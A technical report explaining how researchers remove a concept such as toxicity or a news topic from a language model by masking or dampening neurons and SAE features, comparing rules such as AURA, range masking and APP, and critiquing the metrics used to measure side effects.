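# Removing a concept from a language model by masking or partly suppressing its internal units

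## Background: concepts, neurons and why one unit serves several concepts

Concept erasure aims to stop a trained language model from recognising or producing one kind of content, such as insults or sports news, while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The model represents text as long lists of numbers, some of which rise or fall with the content in question. In one family of methods, researchers look for the numbers that track the concept and change them while the model runs, without training it further. Full masking sets these numbers to zero on every input. Partial suppression reduces them by a smaller amount, or only when they take certain values. A number that tracks insults often tracks other things too, so using either method to remove one concept also affects others.

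Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. BERT-base, an early and small transformer, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used it for experiments that come up again below. Each layer has two parts. The attention module lets the vector of one token take in information from the vectors of other tokens. The feed-forward network then works on each vector separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list (3,072 numbers in BERT-base), puts each number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Leaving out constant terms, for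 an input H,

FFN(H) = gelu(H W₁) W₂

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and gelu is the non-linear function, which passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. The vector that leaves the layer is its hidden state, and the next layer takes it as input. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for a word, or a classifier attached at that point converts it into a label.

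Dai and colleagues treat the feed-forward network as a kind of memory. Each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers multiplies one row of W₂, and the output is the sum of the scaled rows. Setting an intermediate number to zero therefore removes its row from the sum, and halving the number halves that row's contribution.

### Neurons

In this report, a unit is any single internal number that a researcher can change, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. A neuron is a unit of the original model, but papers differ on which units they call neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as one coordinate of a layer's hidden state. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) counts each output of the linear layers outside attention, before the non-linear function. Dai and colleagues use the intermediate numbers of the feed-forward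 network, after that function.

These choices affect what suppressing a "neuron" does. Zeroing a coordinate of the hidden state removes contributions from attention, the feed-forward network and earlier layers all at once, whereas zeroing an intermediate number removes only the contribution made through its own row of W₂. Zeroing a value has the same effect before or after the non-linear function, because gelu maps zero to zero, but halving a value before gelu does not exactly halve the result, because the function is curved. Two studies of "neurons" can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the method they are testing.

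### Concepts

In this literature, a concept is whatever a set of labels picks out. *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021) defines a concept by examples, using between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contain it and a larger number, within the same limits, that do not, because sentences without the concept vary much more. This definition let the researchers distinguish "lead" the metal from the "lead" in a race. Suau and colleagues (2024) defined toxicity with 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a collection of Wikipedia comments. A concept defined this way excludes anything its examples don't cover. Their intervention failed against a few prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish, which they explain by saying that the toxic sentences did not necessarily cover those ideas.

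Haider and colleagues instead treat the labels in classification datasets as concepts. In AG News, every item has one of four labels (world, sports, business, science and technology). *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) adds labels on single words, such as parts of speech. The target concept (the one to remove) and the auxiliary concepts (the ones to spare) come from the same list and are mutually exclusive. A story about a football club's finances must therefore be labelled either sports or business, even though it involves both.

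### Why units serve several concepts

A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks among the most active for more than one concept, and they find such neurons in every dataset they examined.

The usual explanation for why one unit serves several concepts is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than units, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many units, and these patterns overlap. For example, suppose a layer has two units and three concepts. Concept A produces the values (1, 0), concept B produces (−0.5, 0.87) and concept C produces (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers can distinguish the three patterns, but the first unit is active in all of them. Setting that unit to zero deletes A but also removes the −0.5 from B and C. Setting it to zero only when its value is close to 1 deletes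 A and leaves B and C unchanged, which is the basic argument for partial suppression. This argument assumes that the concepts occur one at a time. If A and B occur together and their patterns add, the layer's values are (0.5, 0.87). The first value is then too far from 1 to be set to zero, so A is not removed.

A shortage of units may not be the only reason one neuron serves several concepts. Haider and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's random starting weights produced these polysemantic neurons even when the network had enough capacity. They also point to how words are split into tokens, because the same fragment can appear in words with different meanings. If so, giving a model more units would not be enough to separate its concepts.

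Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate concepts that share the same units. An SAE is an additional network attached to one layer of a trained model. Its first half converts the layer's activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and its second half rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and a small number of active entries. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will then represent a single concept. With Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Fereidouni and colleagues used one SAE with about 16,000 features, of which 116 are active at a time, and another with about 65,000, of which 93 are active. To remove a concept through an SAE, a researcher changes the relevant features and passes the rebuilt activations on to the next layer.

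SAEs don't fully separate concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues found less sharing among SAE features than among neurons, and even less in the larger SAE, but some features still served several concepts. Training SAEs also takes computing time, and Haider and colleagues list known defects such as features that never activate, features that duplicate one another, and results that vary with the starting weights.

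### From the sentiment neuron to expert neurons

Interest in single units is older than language models. Neuroscientists long focused on single neurons that respond much more strongly to some inputs than to others, partly because of the technical limits on recording neural activity. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) raises the question of how much such neurons matter and describes how to test this by ablation, which means silencing a neuron and measuring the effect on the network's output.

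A famous early example of a single unit that tracks a concept in language processing is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Among its 4,096 units they found one whose value separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. When they fixed this unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively. The result may not hold for other concepts, because few are as common in ordinary text as sentiment is in product reviews. They also did not test what happens when the unit is switched off.

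In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scored units in image classifiers by how selectively they responded to one class of image. They then measured the units' importance by setting them to zero and recording the rise in error. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a larger one for photographs, and many highly selective units could be removed with little effect. They also tried holding units at their average value, but this did more harm than setting them to zero, so they used zero throughout. Any method that selects units by how well they detect a concept may therefore choose units that have little influence on what the network does.

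Ablations in language networks point to a second problem, redundancy. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of recurrent networks for translation and language modelling, then ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. For English, in a translation network, the classifier scored 93.5% with all neurons. It scored 69.8% when all but the top-ranked tenth were set to zero, and 89.1% after retraining on that tenth. A classifier retrained on only the lowest-ranked tenth still reached 80.6%, so zeroing the neurons most associated with a property would have left much of the information in place. Categories also differed in how many neurons they depended on. The names of the months depended on a couple, and nouns and verbs on several dozen. Some neurons served more than one grammatical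 property.

Dai and colleagues extended the method to transformers and to facts. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as one asking for the capital of Ireland, and estimated how much each intermediate neuron contributed to the right answer by raising its value step by step from zero and adding up the effect. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Setting neurons chosen for high activation to zero lowered it by only 1.5%. Two facts of different kinds shared 1.92 of their roughly four high-activation neurons on average, compared with 0.09 of their knowledge neurons. The choice of units can therefore matter more than what is done to them. Haider and colleagues and Fereidouni and colleagues nevertheless choose units by activation. Haider and colleagues compared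 three rankings on their own classification tasks and found that ranking by activation suppressed the target most strongly, while all three did similar damage elsewhere.

In the same work, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole types of fact, such as place of birth and occupation, by setting the rows of W₂ that belong to 20 neurons to zero. They measured the result by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased type and by 1% to 10% on the others. The effects of suppressing neurons also vary between models. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), suppressing neurons tied to singular verbs clearly lowered the probability of singular verbs in GPT-2 and hardly affected plural ones, but the effects were weaker in the larger LLaMA-2.

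A parallel line of work used units to add a concept. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) reports that forcing more "expert" units brings more of a concept into the generated text. Suau and colleagues developed the idea in 2021, ranking units by how well each one alone detected the concept and fixing the best at their average value when the concept is present. When they fixed 60 of the 414,720 units they examined in GPT2-L for "bird", the model continued "Once upon a time" with a story about an invasion of house sparrows. When they fixed 200, it just repeated the word "bird". They also mention briefly, without giving figures, that setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept. A plausible reason is redundancy, since a few units can supply a signal that later layers act on, but other units can still supply it when those few are silenced. Suau and colleagues followed up on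 that remark in 2024 and found that zeroing was mildly effective against toxicity if they chose the right number of units.

### What ideal erasure would be

Haider and colleagues state the goal formally, and Fereidouni and colleagues repeat it. Let M(x) be the label that the original model gives to an input x, let c be the target concept, and let M′ be the model after the intervention. Ideal erasure requires

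M′(x) ≠ M(x) whenever M(x) = c,
M′(x) = M(x) whenever M(x) ≠ c.

The modified model must no longer assign the label c to any input the original model labelled c, and it must answer exactly as before on every other input. The standard is the original model's own answers, including its mistakes, so a sports story that it labelled business should keep that label. This definition covers only labels. With only two labels, positive and negative, a model that answers "negative" to every input has perfectly erased "positive" by this definition, though it may still hold all the information needed to tell the two apart. Generated text has no single label to compare, and Suau and colleagues (2024) use the looser criterion of less toxicity with unchanged perplexity on ordinary text.

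How close an intervention must come to the ideal depends on its purpose. Haider and colleagues use erasure mainly to test what a unit, or a range of its values, does. If they have attributed it to the right concept, removing it should impair the model on that concept and little else. The modified model does not need to be usable afterwards, and the experimenter knows the correct label of every input. Suau and colleagues want a less toxic model that people can use. They permanently scale rows of the weight matrices that produce the chosen neurons, so the change affects every text the model reads or writes, most of which has nothing to do with toxicity.

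## The interventions, from setting a unit to zero to scaling it by probability

Suppressing a concept through a model's units requires choosing which units to change, which of their values to replace, and what to replace them with. The published methods differ in all three choices at once. In the formulas, x is one unit's activation on one input, x′ is its value after the intervention, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations on inputs with the target concept.

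### Choosing the units

Haider and colleagues mostly rank neurons by mean absolute activation. They run the model on every training input that carries the target concept and average the size of each neuron's activation, ignoring its sign because large negative values also carry information. For n such inputs, the score of neuron j is

s(j) = (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) / n

where x₁ to xₙ are that neuron's activations. This ranking takes no account of the other concepts. A neuron that averages 50 on every kind of news outranks one that averages 5 on sports and 2 on everything else, although only the second helps to tell sports apart. It is no surprise, then, that the lists for different concepts share many neurons. In GPT-2, the top 30% for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlap by more than 60%.

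Another ranking comes from a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the concept from the layer's activations. The probe has one weight per neuron and concept, and the neurons with the largest absolute weights rank highest. This ranking does compare concepts, but a neuron whose values run into the hundreds can rank low, because even a small weight gives it a large effect on the classifier. And if ten neurons carry the same signal, a probe can work well with most of its weight on one or two of them, so the rest rank low and are not erased.

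A simpler comparison needs no classifier. Haider and colleagues take the mean activation q(c) of a neuron on each concept c and add up the differences between all pairs of concepts:

r = Σ |q(c) − q(c′)|

Because the sum covers every pair, it gives one ranking for the whole set of labels, not one specific to the target. It also ignores spread, so a neuron with means of 5 and 2 gets the same score whether its values stay within 1 of the mean or vary by 20, although in the second case a single activation is very weak evidence about the concept. Haider and colleagues still preferred this ranking for pronouns, brackets and other single-word concepts, where ranking by activation erased about as well but raised perplexity more.

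Suau and colleagues test how well each neuron detects toxic sentences. For every sentence in their toxic and non-toxic sets, they record the highest value the neuron reaches on any token. They then compute the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gives a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect detector scores 1, and the chance level is always 0.5. The 2021 study of self-conditioning had ranked units by average precision, whose chance level depends on the share of positive examples and is about 0.2 with 500 toxic sentences out of 2,500. When Suau and colleagues compared the two rankings, they found that both behaved similarly.

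AUROC depends only on the order of the activation values, so large activations on every input do not raise a neuron's score. A neuron whose activation falls when toxicity appears scores below 0.5, and Suau and colleagues do not modify it, even though a neuron with an AUROC of 0.1 separates the two sets of sentences as well as one with 0.9.

The number of units changed also varies widely. Haider and colleagues change half the neurons of one layer in GPT-2 and BERT, and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. In their comparison of erasure methods, Fereidouni and colleagues change between 10% and 40% of the units for full masking, range masking and adaptive dampening, depending on the model and dataset. They set no such limit for AURA and APP, where the formula determines how strongly to change each unit in the layer. A difference in their results between APP and full masking therefore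 reflects both the rule and the number of units. For SAEs, they first exclude every feature that is active on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs, because a feature that is nearly always off leaves little to suppress.

### Rules that treat every activation alike

Full masking needs only the list of chosen units:

x′ = 0

Mean replacement also sets a unit to a constant, but one taken from the unit's normal behaviour:

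x′ = m

Haider and colleagues define m as the unit's average on ordinary Wikipedia text. Using an average over texts that contain the concept, as in the 2021 study, would add the concept instead of removing it.

Constant dampening keeps part of the signal:

x′ = αx, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

Setting α to 0 masks the neurons fully, and setting it to 1 changes nothing. Suau and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.1 and found 0.5 a good compromise for most of their models. The drawback is that the user has to choose both α and the number of neurons, and the best combination differs from model to model.

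AURA removes both choices by deriving each neuron's factor from its AUROC. Suau and colleagues first rescale the AUROC to the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one, and subtract the result from 1:

Gini = 2(AUROC − 0.5)
α = 1 − Gini = 2(1 − AUROC)
x′ = αx if AUROC > 0.5, otherwise x′ = x

AURA sets the activation of a perfect toxicity detector to zero, halves that of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75, and leaves a neuron at chance level unchanged. In the models that Suau and colleagues examined, the smallest factors were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so AURA silenced no neuron completely. By the formula, those factors correspond to an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 for the best single detector of toxicity. Most neurons had factors close to 1.

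Because the factor α is the same for every input, it can be built into the model's parameters. A linear layer computes z = Wu + b from its input u, and each neuron, as Suau and colleagues define it, is one entry of z. Multiplying the matching row of W and the matching entry of b by α scales the neuron permanently. The edited model runs as fast as the original and needs no extra code. Mean replacement could also be made permanent by setting the row of W to zeros and the entry of b to m.

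*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) applies AURA's formula to models that read images as well as text. It leaves the weights untouched, so users can switch the intervention off. Each time the model runs, the layer's activations are multiplied by a diagonal matrix S that contains the scaling factors. *SGM* also replaces the cut-off of 0.5 with an adjustable threshold, which limits how many neurons are changed but makes the factor jump at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a neuron just above it gets a factor of 0.8 and one just below it gets 1.

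Editing a row of weights works only if that row alone produces the unit. The neurons of Haider and colleagues are coordinates of the hidden state, which no single row determines, so scaling them even by a fixed factor requires an extra step when the model runs. With an SAE feature, a researcher can build the factor into the second half of the SAE, but the SAE must then run inside the model.

### Rules that depend on the activation

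The remaining rules read the activation before they decide what to do with it, and so they can run only while the model is processing text. Haider and colleagues give them a common form:

x′ = φ(x) if μ − 2.5σ ≤ x ≤ μ + 2.5σ
x′ = x otherwise

The interval is the range of activations typical of the target concept, and φ is the change the researcher applies to values inside it. Range masking sets φ(x) = 0. Haider and colleagues also tried halving the values inside the range or replacing them with the Wikipedia mean, so the choice of when to intervene is independent of the choice of new value. A range extending 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean covers 98.8% of the target's activations if these follow a normal distribution. A wider range would include a few more of them, but also more activations that belong to other concepts.

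Adaptive dampening varies the strength inside the range:

a(x) = β · |x − μ| / (2.5σ)
x′ = a(x) · x

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, which Haider and colleagues set to 0.5 for all neurons. At the target's mean, a(x) is 0, so the activation is set to zero. Towards the ends of the range a(x) rises to β, so the unit keeps half its value there, and just outside the range it keeps all of it. The share of the activation that the unit keeps therefore grows with distance from the mean, so short descriptions of the dampening as proportional to that distance are easy to misread.

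Range masking and adaptive dampening both compute the range from the target concept's activations alone, so they suppress a value near μ just as strongly when another concept frequently produces the same value.

APP brings the other concepts in. For each concept m, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate a density f_m(x), which says how common the activation x is on inputs with that concept. If c is the target, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an observed activation came from c:

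π(x) = f_c(x) / Σ f_m(x)

The sum runs over all the concepts in the dataset, including c. APP then multiplies the activation by the probability that it came from something else:

x′ = [1 − π(x)] · x if μ − 2.5σ ≤ x ≤ μ + 2.5σ
x′ = x otherwise

Fereidouni and colleagues keep the range because they consider the estimated densities unreliable in the tails, where there are few examples. 

The formula also assumes that all concepts have the same prior probability. This suits a test set with balanced labels, but the target is usually rarer in ordinary text, so APP overestimates π there. Suppose one text in ten contains the target concept and the rest contain a single alternative. An activation equally common under both then has a 10% chance of coming from the target, but APP estimates 50% and halves the activation. APP also assigns probabilities to text that fits none of the labels. If the labels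 are four kinds of news, including sports, a recipe still gets a probability of being sports.

The number of labels matters for a similar reason. If a unit responds identically to k concepts, π(x) is 1/k for every activation in the range. APP therefore multiplies this uninformative unit by 0.5 with two labels, 0.75 with the four labels of AG News, and 0.93 with the 14 of DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopaedia entries sorted by subject. AURA would not change the unit, since its AUROC is 0.5.

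These rules also require different amounts of computation. Range masking and adaptive dampening need only a mean and a standard deviation for each unit, while APP needs a density curve for every combination of unit and concept. Estimating the density directly would mean comparing each new activation with all the training activations, so Fereidouni and colleagues sort the training activations into 2,048 bins in advance and compare each new activation with the bin centres instead. Using more bins would make the density estimates more accurate but would slow the model down.

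Suau and colleagues had suggested intervening only when the model detects the unwanted concept, and speculated that this would preserve more of the original abilities than AURA does. The range rules partly do this, but they adjust each unit based on its own value alone. If an activation is equally common for sports and for business, APP halves it even when a hundred other units in the layer clearly show that the story is about business. A detector that pooled the units could leave the activations for that story unchanged.

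### One unit under every rule

This example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a unit's activations average 5 on the target concept and 2 on one other concept, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Mean replacement uses the overall mean, which is 2.3 if a tenth of ordinary text carries the target concept and the rest carries the other one. Constant dampening uses a factor of 0.5, and adaptive dampening uses β = 0.5. The table gives the unit's value after each intervention. In the last two columns, the target's mean is 3 instead of 5, and everything else stays the same.

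| Rule | Target mean 5: x = 5 | Target mean 5: x = 3.5 | Target mean 5: x = 2 | Target mean 3: x = 3 | Target mean 3: x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean replacement | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Constant dampening | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| AURA | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Range masking | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive dampening | 0 | 1.05 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
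| APP | 0.05 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.24 |

With the target's mean at 5, the range runs from 2.5 to 7.5. It includes 98.8% of the target's activations and 30.9% of the other concept's. The second figure is a share of one unit's activations, not the share of texts affected. If a layer has 100 such units and they vary independently, nearly every text about the other concept loses some of them, about 31 on average.

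APP suppresses activations less where the two distributions overlap. It multiplies an activation of 5 by 0.01 and one of 3.5 by 0.5, and leaves one of 2 unchanged because it is outside the range. Only 6.7% of the other concept's activations are above 3.5, where APP removes at least half of the value. However, 6.7% of the target's activations are below 3.5 and keep at least half of their value.

AURA gives this unit an AUROC of 0.98 and therefore a factor of about 0.03, which applies to both concepts. For a unit that separates the concepts this well, AURA is nearly the same as full masking, so the other concept loses its signal too. AURA's advantage is in how it treats units that separate the concepts badly.

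The table leaves out unusually strong activations. An activation of 7 almost certainly comes from the target, but adaptive dampening keeps 40% of it, the same share as for an activation of 3, because both are two standard deviations from the mean. An activation of 8 is outside the range, so range masking, adaptive dampening and APP all leave it unchanged. Activations above the range make up only 0.6% of the target's activations, but they may include the texts in which the concept is most pronounced. A range with no upper limit would include them in this example.

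Moving the target's mean to 3 removes most of the range rules' advantage. The range now runs from 0.5 to 5.5 and contains 93% of the other concept's activations, so range masking is almost the same as full masking. AURA's factor rises to 0.48. APP removes 62% of a typical target activation and 38% of a typical activation of the other concept. A rule based on the activation's value can spare the other concept only to the extent that the two concepts' values differ. Where they overlap, suppressing the target more strongly also does more damage to the other concept.

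The strongest toxicity neurons that Suau and colleagues found fall between the two cases. If their activations followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 would put the toxic and non-toxic means about 1.5 to 1.8 standard deviations apart. Roughly 76% to 85% of the non-toxic values would then lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the toxic mean. This estimate is rough because Suau and colleagues measured each neuron's peak over a whole sentence, while a range rule acts on every token. Still, it suggests that range masking would spare much less on toxicity than in the first half of the example.

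Multiplying activations by a fixed factor above zero also preserves their order. After AURA, the unit in the second case has typical values of 1.44 and 0.96, and its AUROC is still 0.76. The concept has less influence on later layers, but a new classifier that reads this unit could detect the concept as well as before. APP brings the typical values to 1.13 and 1.24, so the unit barely distinguishes the concepts any more.

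### How an intervention damages other behaviour

The most obvious cause of damage in the example is that some units serve several concepts. How often this happens depends partly on how the researchers choose the units. When Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each part of speech in Gemma-2-2B, about 38% of the neurons on the combined list were in the top 80 for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs alike. With the smaller SAE, the figure was about 18%. Zeroing the top units for nouns therefore directly removes many of the top units for verbs.

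Setting a unit to zero can do damage of its own, because zero is an unusual value for many units. One neuron that Fereidouni and colleagues plot for Gemma-2-2B takes values between roughly 120 and 240 on all four kinds of news, while another ranges from about −20 to 20. The second neuron often has a value of zero anyway, but the later parts of the model have probably never received a zero from the first, and they were trained on the values they did receive. Choosing units by mean absolute activation makes this worse, because it picks the units that are usually furthest from zero.

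Suau and colleagues suspect that this is why zeroing works on a limited number of neurons but severely damages the model when applied to more. They conjecture that dampened neurons still pass on information about the context, which lets the rest of the network function more normally. Haider and colleagues write that zeroing distorts the distribution of activations, and argue that range masking does less harm because it removes only a slice of that distribution. But range masking also creates a gap. In the first case of the example, an activation of 2.4 stays at 2.4 and an activation of 2.6 becomes 0, so a tiny difference in activation between two texts becomes a large one.

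Zeroing the unit shifts the model's output even if the next step is purely linear. Suppose that step multiplies the unit by a weight w and adds the result to the score of some word. If the unit averages 5 on target texts and 2 on texts about the other concept, zeroing it lowers the score by 5w on a typical target text and by 2w on a typical text about the other concept. Only the difference of 3w is specific to the target. The remaining 2w is a constant that the model's other weights have adjusted to. Setting the unit to 2 would remove the difference and leave the average score on texts about the other concept unchanged.

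For this reason, researchers who silence units to measure their importance often avoid zero. In mean ablation, they fix the unit at its average. In resampling ablation, they give it the value it takes on another, randomly chosen input, so the value is one the unit really produces. In optimal ablation, they search for the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions on average. None of these is fully neutral. A mean removes all variation in the unit, including the part that other concepts rely on, and a resampled value may be inconsistent with the rest of the vector. When many units change together, each can have an ordinary value even though no text would produce the combination.

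Replacing a neuron's value with its average can also do more harm than setting it to zero, contrary to what the argument for averages suggests. Morcos and colleagues found this in image classifiers, and Haider and colleagues found it in Llama-3.2-3B. On the DBpedia concepts, replacing whole neurons with their Wikipedia mean raised perplexity more than setting them to zero did. Haider and colleagues do not explain why. Mean replacement did far less damage when applied only inside the range, which suggests that how often a rule acts can matter more than the value it puts in.

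Subtraction is another way to avoid zero. Haider and colleagues tried it in the form of steering, which adds a multiple of the difference between the concepts' means to the whole activation vector. For a single unit,

x′ = x + a · (mean on the target − mean on the other concepts)

with a negative a. In the example the difference is 3, so a = −1 moves a typical target activation from 5 to 2, exactly where the other concept has its mean. Applied to every input, the same shift would push the other concept from 2 to −1. Haider and colleagues therefore also tested a version that shifts only the units whose activations lie in the target's range, which in the example leaves a value of 2 alone.

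The third route to damage runs through normalisation layers, and it can affect units that the researcher never touched. Transformers keep the size of their hidden states under control by rescaling them at several points. In one common form, the layer divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all d coordinates, and then multiplies it by a learned constant g:

yᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

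Every coordinate appears in the denominator, so changing one changes the output for all of them. For a hidden state of (6, 2, 2, 2) with all the constants g set to 1, the root mean square is 3.46, and the layer turns the three small coordinates into 0.58 each. If a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero, the root mean square falls to 1.73 and the other three come out at 1.15, so whatever they represent counts twice as much in the next step.

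The same arithmetic weakens dampening. Halving the 6 gives (3, 2, 2, 2), and after normalisation the first coordinate is only 24% below its original value, while the others are 51% above theirs. If the intervention halved all four, normalisation would cancel it completely. APP's shrinking of uninformative units therefore does somewhat less harm, because normalisation removes any reduction that all coordinates share. When an intervention changes a large share of a layer, it also removes less of the concept's signal than the factor in its formula suggests.

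How much this matters depends on where the intervention takes place. Fereidouni and colleagues change the hidden state after the last block of the network. In Gemma-2-2B, little more than a normalisation and the matrix that produces the word scores follows that point. No later feed-forward network receives the altered value, so damage to the prediction has to come from shared units, from lost constants such as the 2w in the example, and from rescaling. Suau and colleagues change neurons in feed-forward networks throughout the model. Those changes join the rest of the hidden state before they reach a normalisation layer, which reduces the rescaling, but every later layer then processes the altered state and can add errors.

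## How damage to other behaviour is measured

An intervention can fail by leaving the target concept intact or by damaging other behaviour. Researchers therefore measure its effect on the target, on the auxiliary concepts and on the model's general abilities. Each measure misses some effects, and which method looks best can depend on the measure used.

### Accuracy and confidence on labelled text

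Fereidouni and colleagues record the model's accuracy on each concept before and after the intervention. The drop in accuracy on the target concept is D, and the average drop over the auxiliary concepts is D′. They calculate the same drops for confidence, the probability the model gives to the label. A precise intervention has a large D and a D′ close to zero.

Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. If the probability of "sports" falls from 0.95 to 0.40 and every other label stays below 0.40, the model still answers "sports" and accuracy stays the same. When Haider and colleagues masked half the neurons of one BERT layer, confidence on the target concepts of DBpedia fell by 0.79, but accuracy fell by only 0.03. Measuring confidence reveals such changes, but confidence can also fall on every concept without changing any answers.

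Accuracy also measures agreement with the true labels, whereas ideal erasure is defined by agreement with the original model's answers. If an intervention makes 5% of the answers on auxiliary concepts wrong and corrects another 5%, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the answers have changed. Some corrections are a by-product of erasure. For example, a model that never answers "sports" cannot mislabel a business story as sports. The share of changed answers would be a stricter measure of damage.

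Averaging over the auxiliary concepts can hide severe damage to one of them. If one of the 13 auxiliary concepts in a DBpedia test drops from 100% accuracy to zero and the others are unharmed, D′ is only 7.7 points. Haider and colleagues report 10% trimmed means over classes, which leave out the most extreme classes when there are enough classes to trim. Reports should therefore also give the damage to the worst-affected concept.

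### Why the difference between the drops misleads

Fereidouni and colleagues combine the two drops into one score, for accuracy and for confidence:

ΔAcc = D(accuracy) − D′(accuracy)
ΔConf = D(confidence) − D′(confidence)

Haider and colleagues use the same symbols for the change on the target alone, so the two papers' columns are not comparable.

The difference between the two drops doesn't show how large either drop is. In this invented example, the original model scores 90% on every concept, and all figures are percentage points.

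| Intervention | Drop on target | Drop on auxiliary concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroys everything | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Weakens the target slightly | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Removes the target | 88 | 70 | 18 |

A useless intervention and a catastrophic one both score zero. The third intervention gets the best score, although the model still recognises the target 70% of the time. The fourth removes the target but badly damages other concepts, which might be acceptable in an experiment on what the units do but not in a product. Readers can't distinguish these situations from the difference score alone. A ratio would be worse, because an intervention that lowered accuracy by one point on the target and a hundredth of a point on the other concepts would score higher than everything in the table.

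Both problems occur in Fereidouni and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-2B. Fully masking the SAE features for parts of speech lowered accuracy by 0.676 on both target and auxiliary concepts, which gave a score of 0. On emotions in the ordinary model, APP scored higher than full masking while lowering accuracy by only 0.066 on target concepts and 0.015 on auxiliary ones, compared with 0.126 and 0.087 for full masking.

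Another defect of the difference in confidence, ΔConf, is that it increases when confidence on the auxiliary concepts rises. In one test on an SAE attached to a DeepSeek model, full masking lowered confidence on the target emotion by 0.329 and raised it on the others by 0.415, so ΔConf was 0.744. More than half of that score came from emotions that the intervention should have left alone. Fereidouni and colleagues list the two changes separately in an appendix, and those figures are more informative than ΔConf.

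### Perplexity on neutral text and on the concept

For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the perplexity after the intervention minus the perplexity before it.

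The same increase in perplexity can mean different amounts of damage in different models. Suau and colleagues report a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 29.07 for GPT2-XL and 5.98 for MPT-7B, so an increase of 2 makes the typical token about 6% less probable in GPT2-XL and 25% less probable in MPT-7B. They nevertheless used the same limit for each model, an increase of less than 2, when they picked the best settings for the competing methods. A percentage increase would be easier to compare across models.

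Wikipedia has many articles about sport, so removing the concept of sport should raise perplexity there somewhat, even if the model loses nothing else. But if a model loses only its grasp of chemistry, its average perplexity over all subjects will hardly change. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how the model writes, because the model always receives the correct preceding words and never has to continue from its own mistakes.

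A rise in perplexity is the intended effect on text that contains the target. Suau and colleagues measured perplexity on six categories of Wikipedia comments, including threats, insults and obscenity, and AURA raised it by a median of 193. But the comments differ from encyclopaedia articles in slang, spelling and tone as well as in toxicity. An intervention that made the model worse at informal English could also raise perplexity more on the comments than on the articles. Non-toxic comments from the same collection would be a better control than Wikipedia articles.

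### General tests

Haider and colleagues test broader abilities with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that an intervention did no harm. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and Llama-3.2-3B started at 53%, only 28 points above chance. MMLU is also insensitive because the model only has to rank the right option above the other three. When Haider and colleagues fully masked neurons for news topics, perplexity rose from 7.0 to 12.8 while MMLU fell only from 53% to 51%.

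Suau and colleagues average the model's scores on five zero-shot tests (the prompt contains no worked examples) of common sense and factual knowledge. A 10-point loss on one test lowers the average by only 2 points. A lower score may also reflect a change of style. Suau and colleagues attribute AURA's lower score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to the model's longer answers.

### Ratings of generated text

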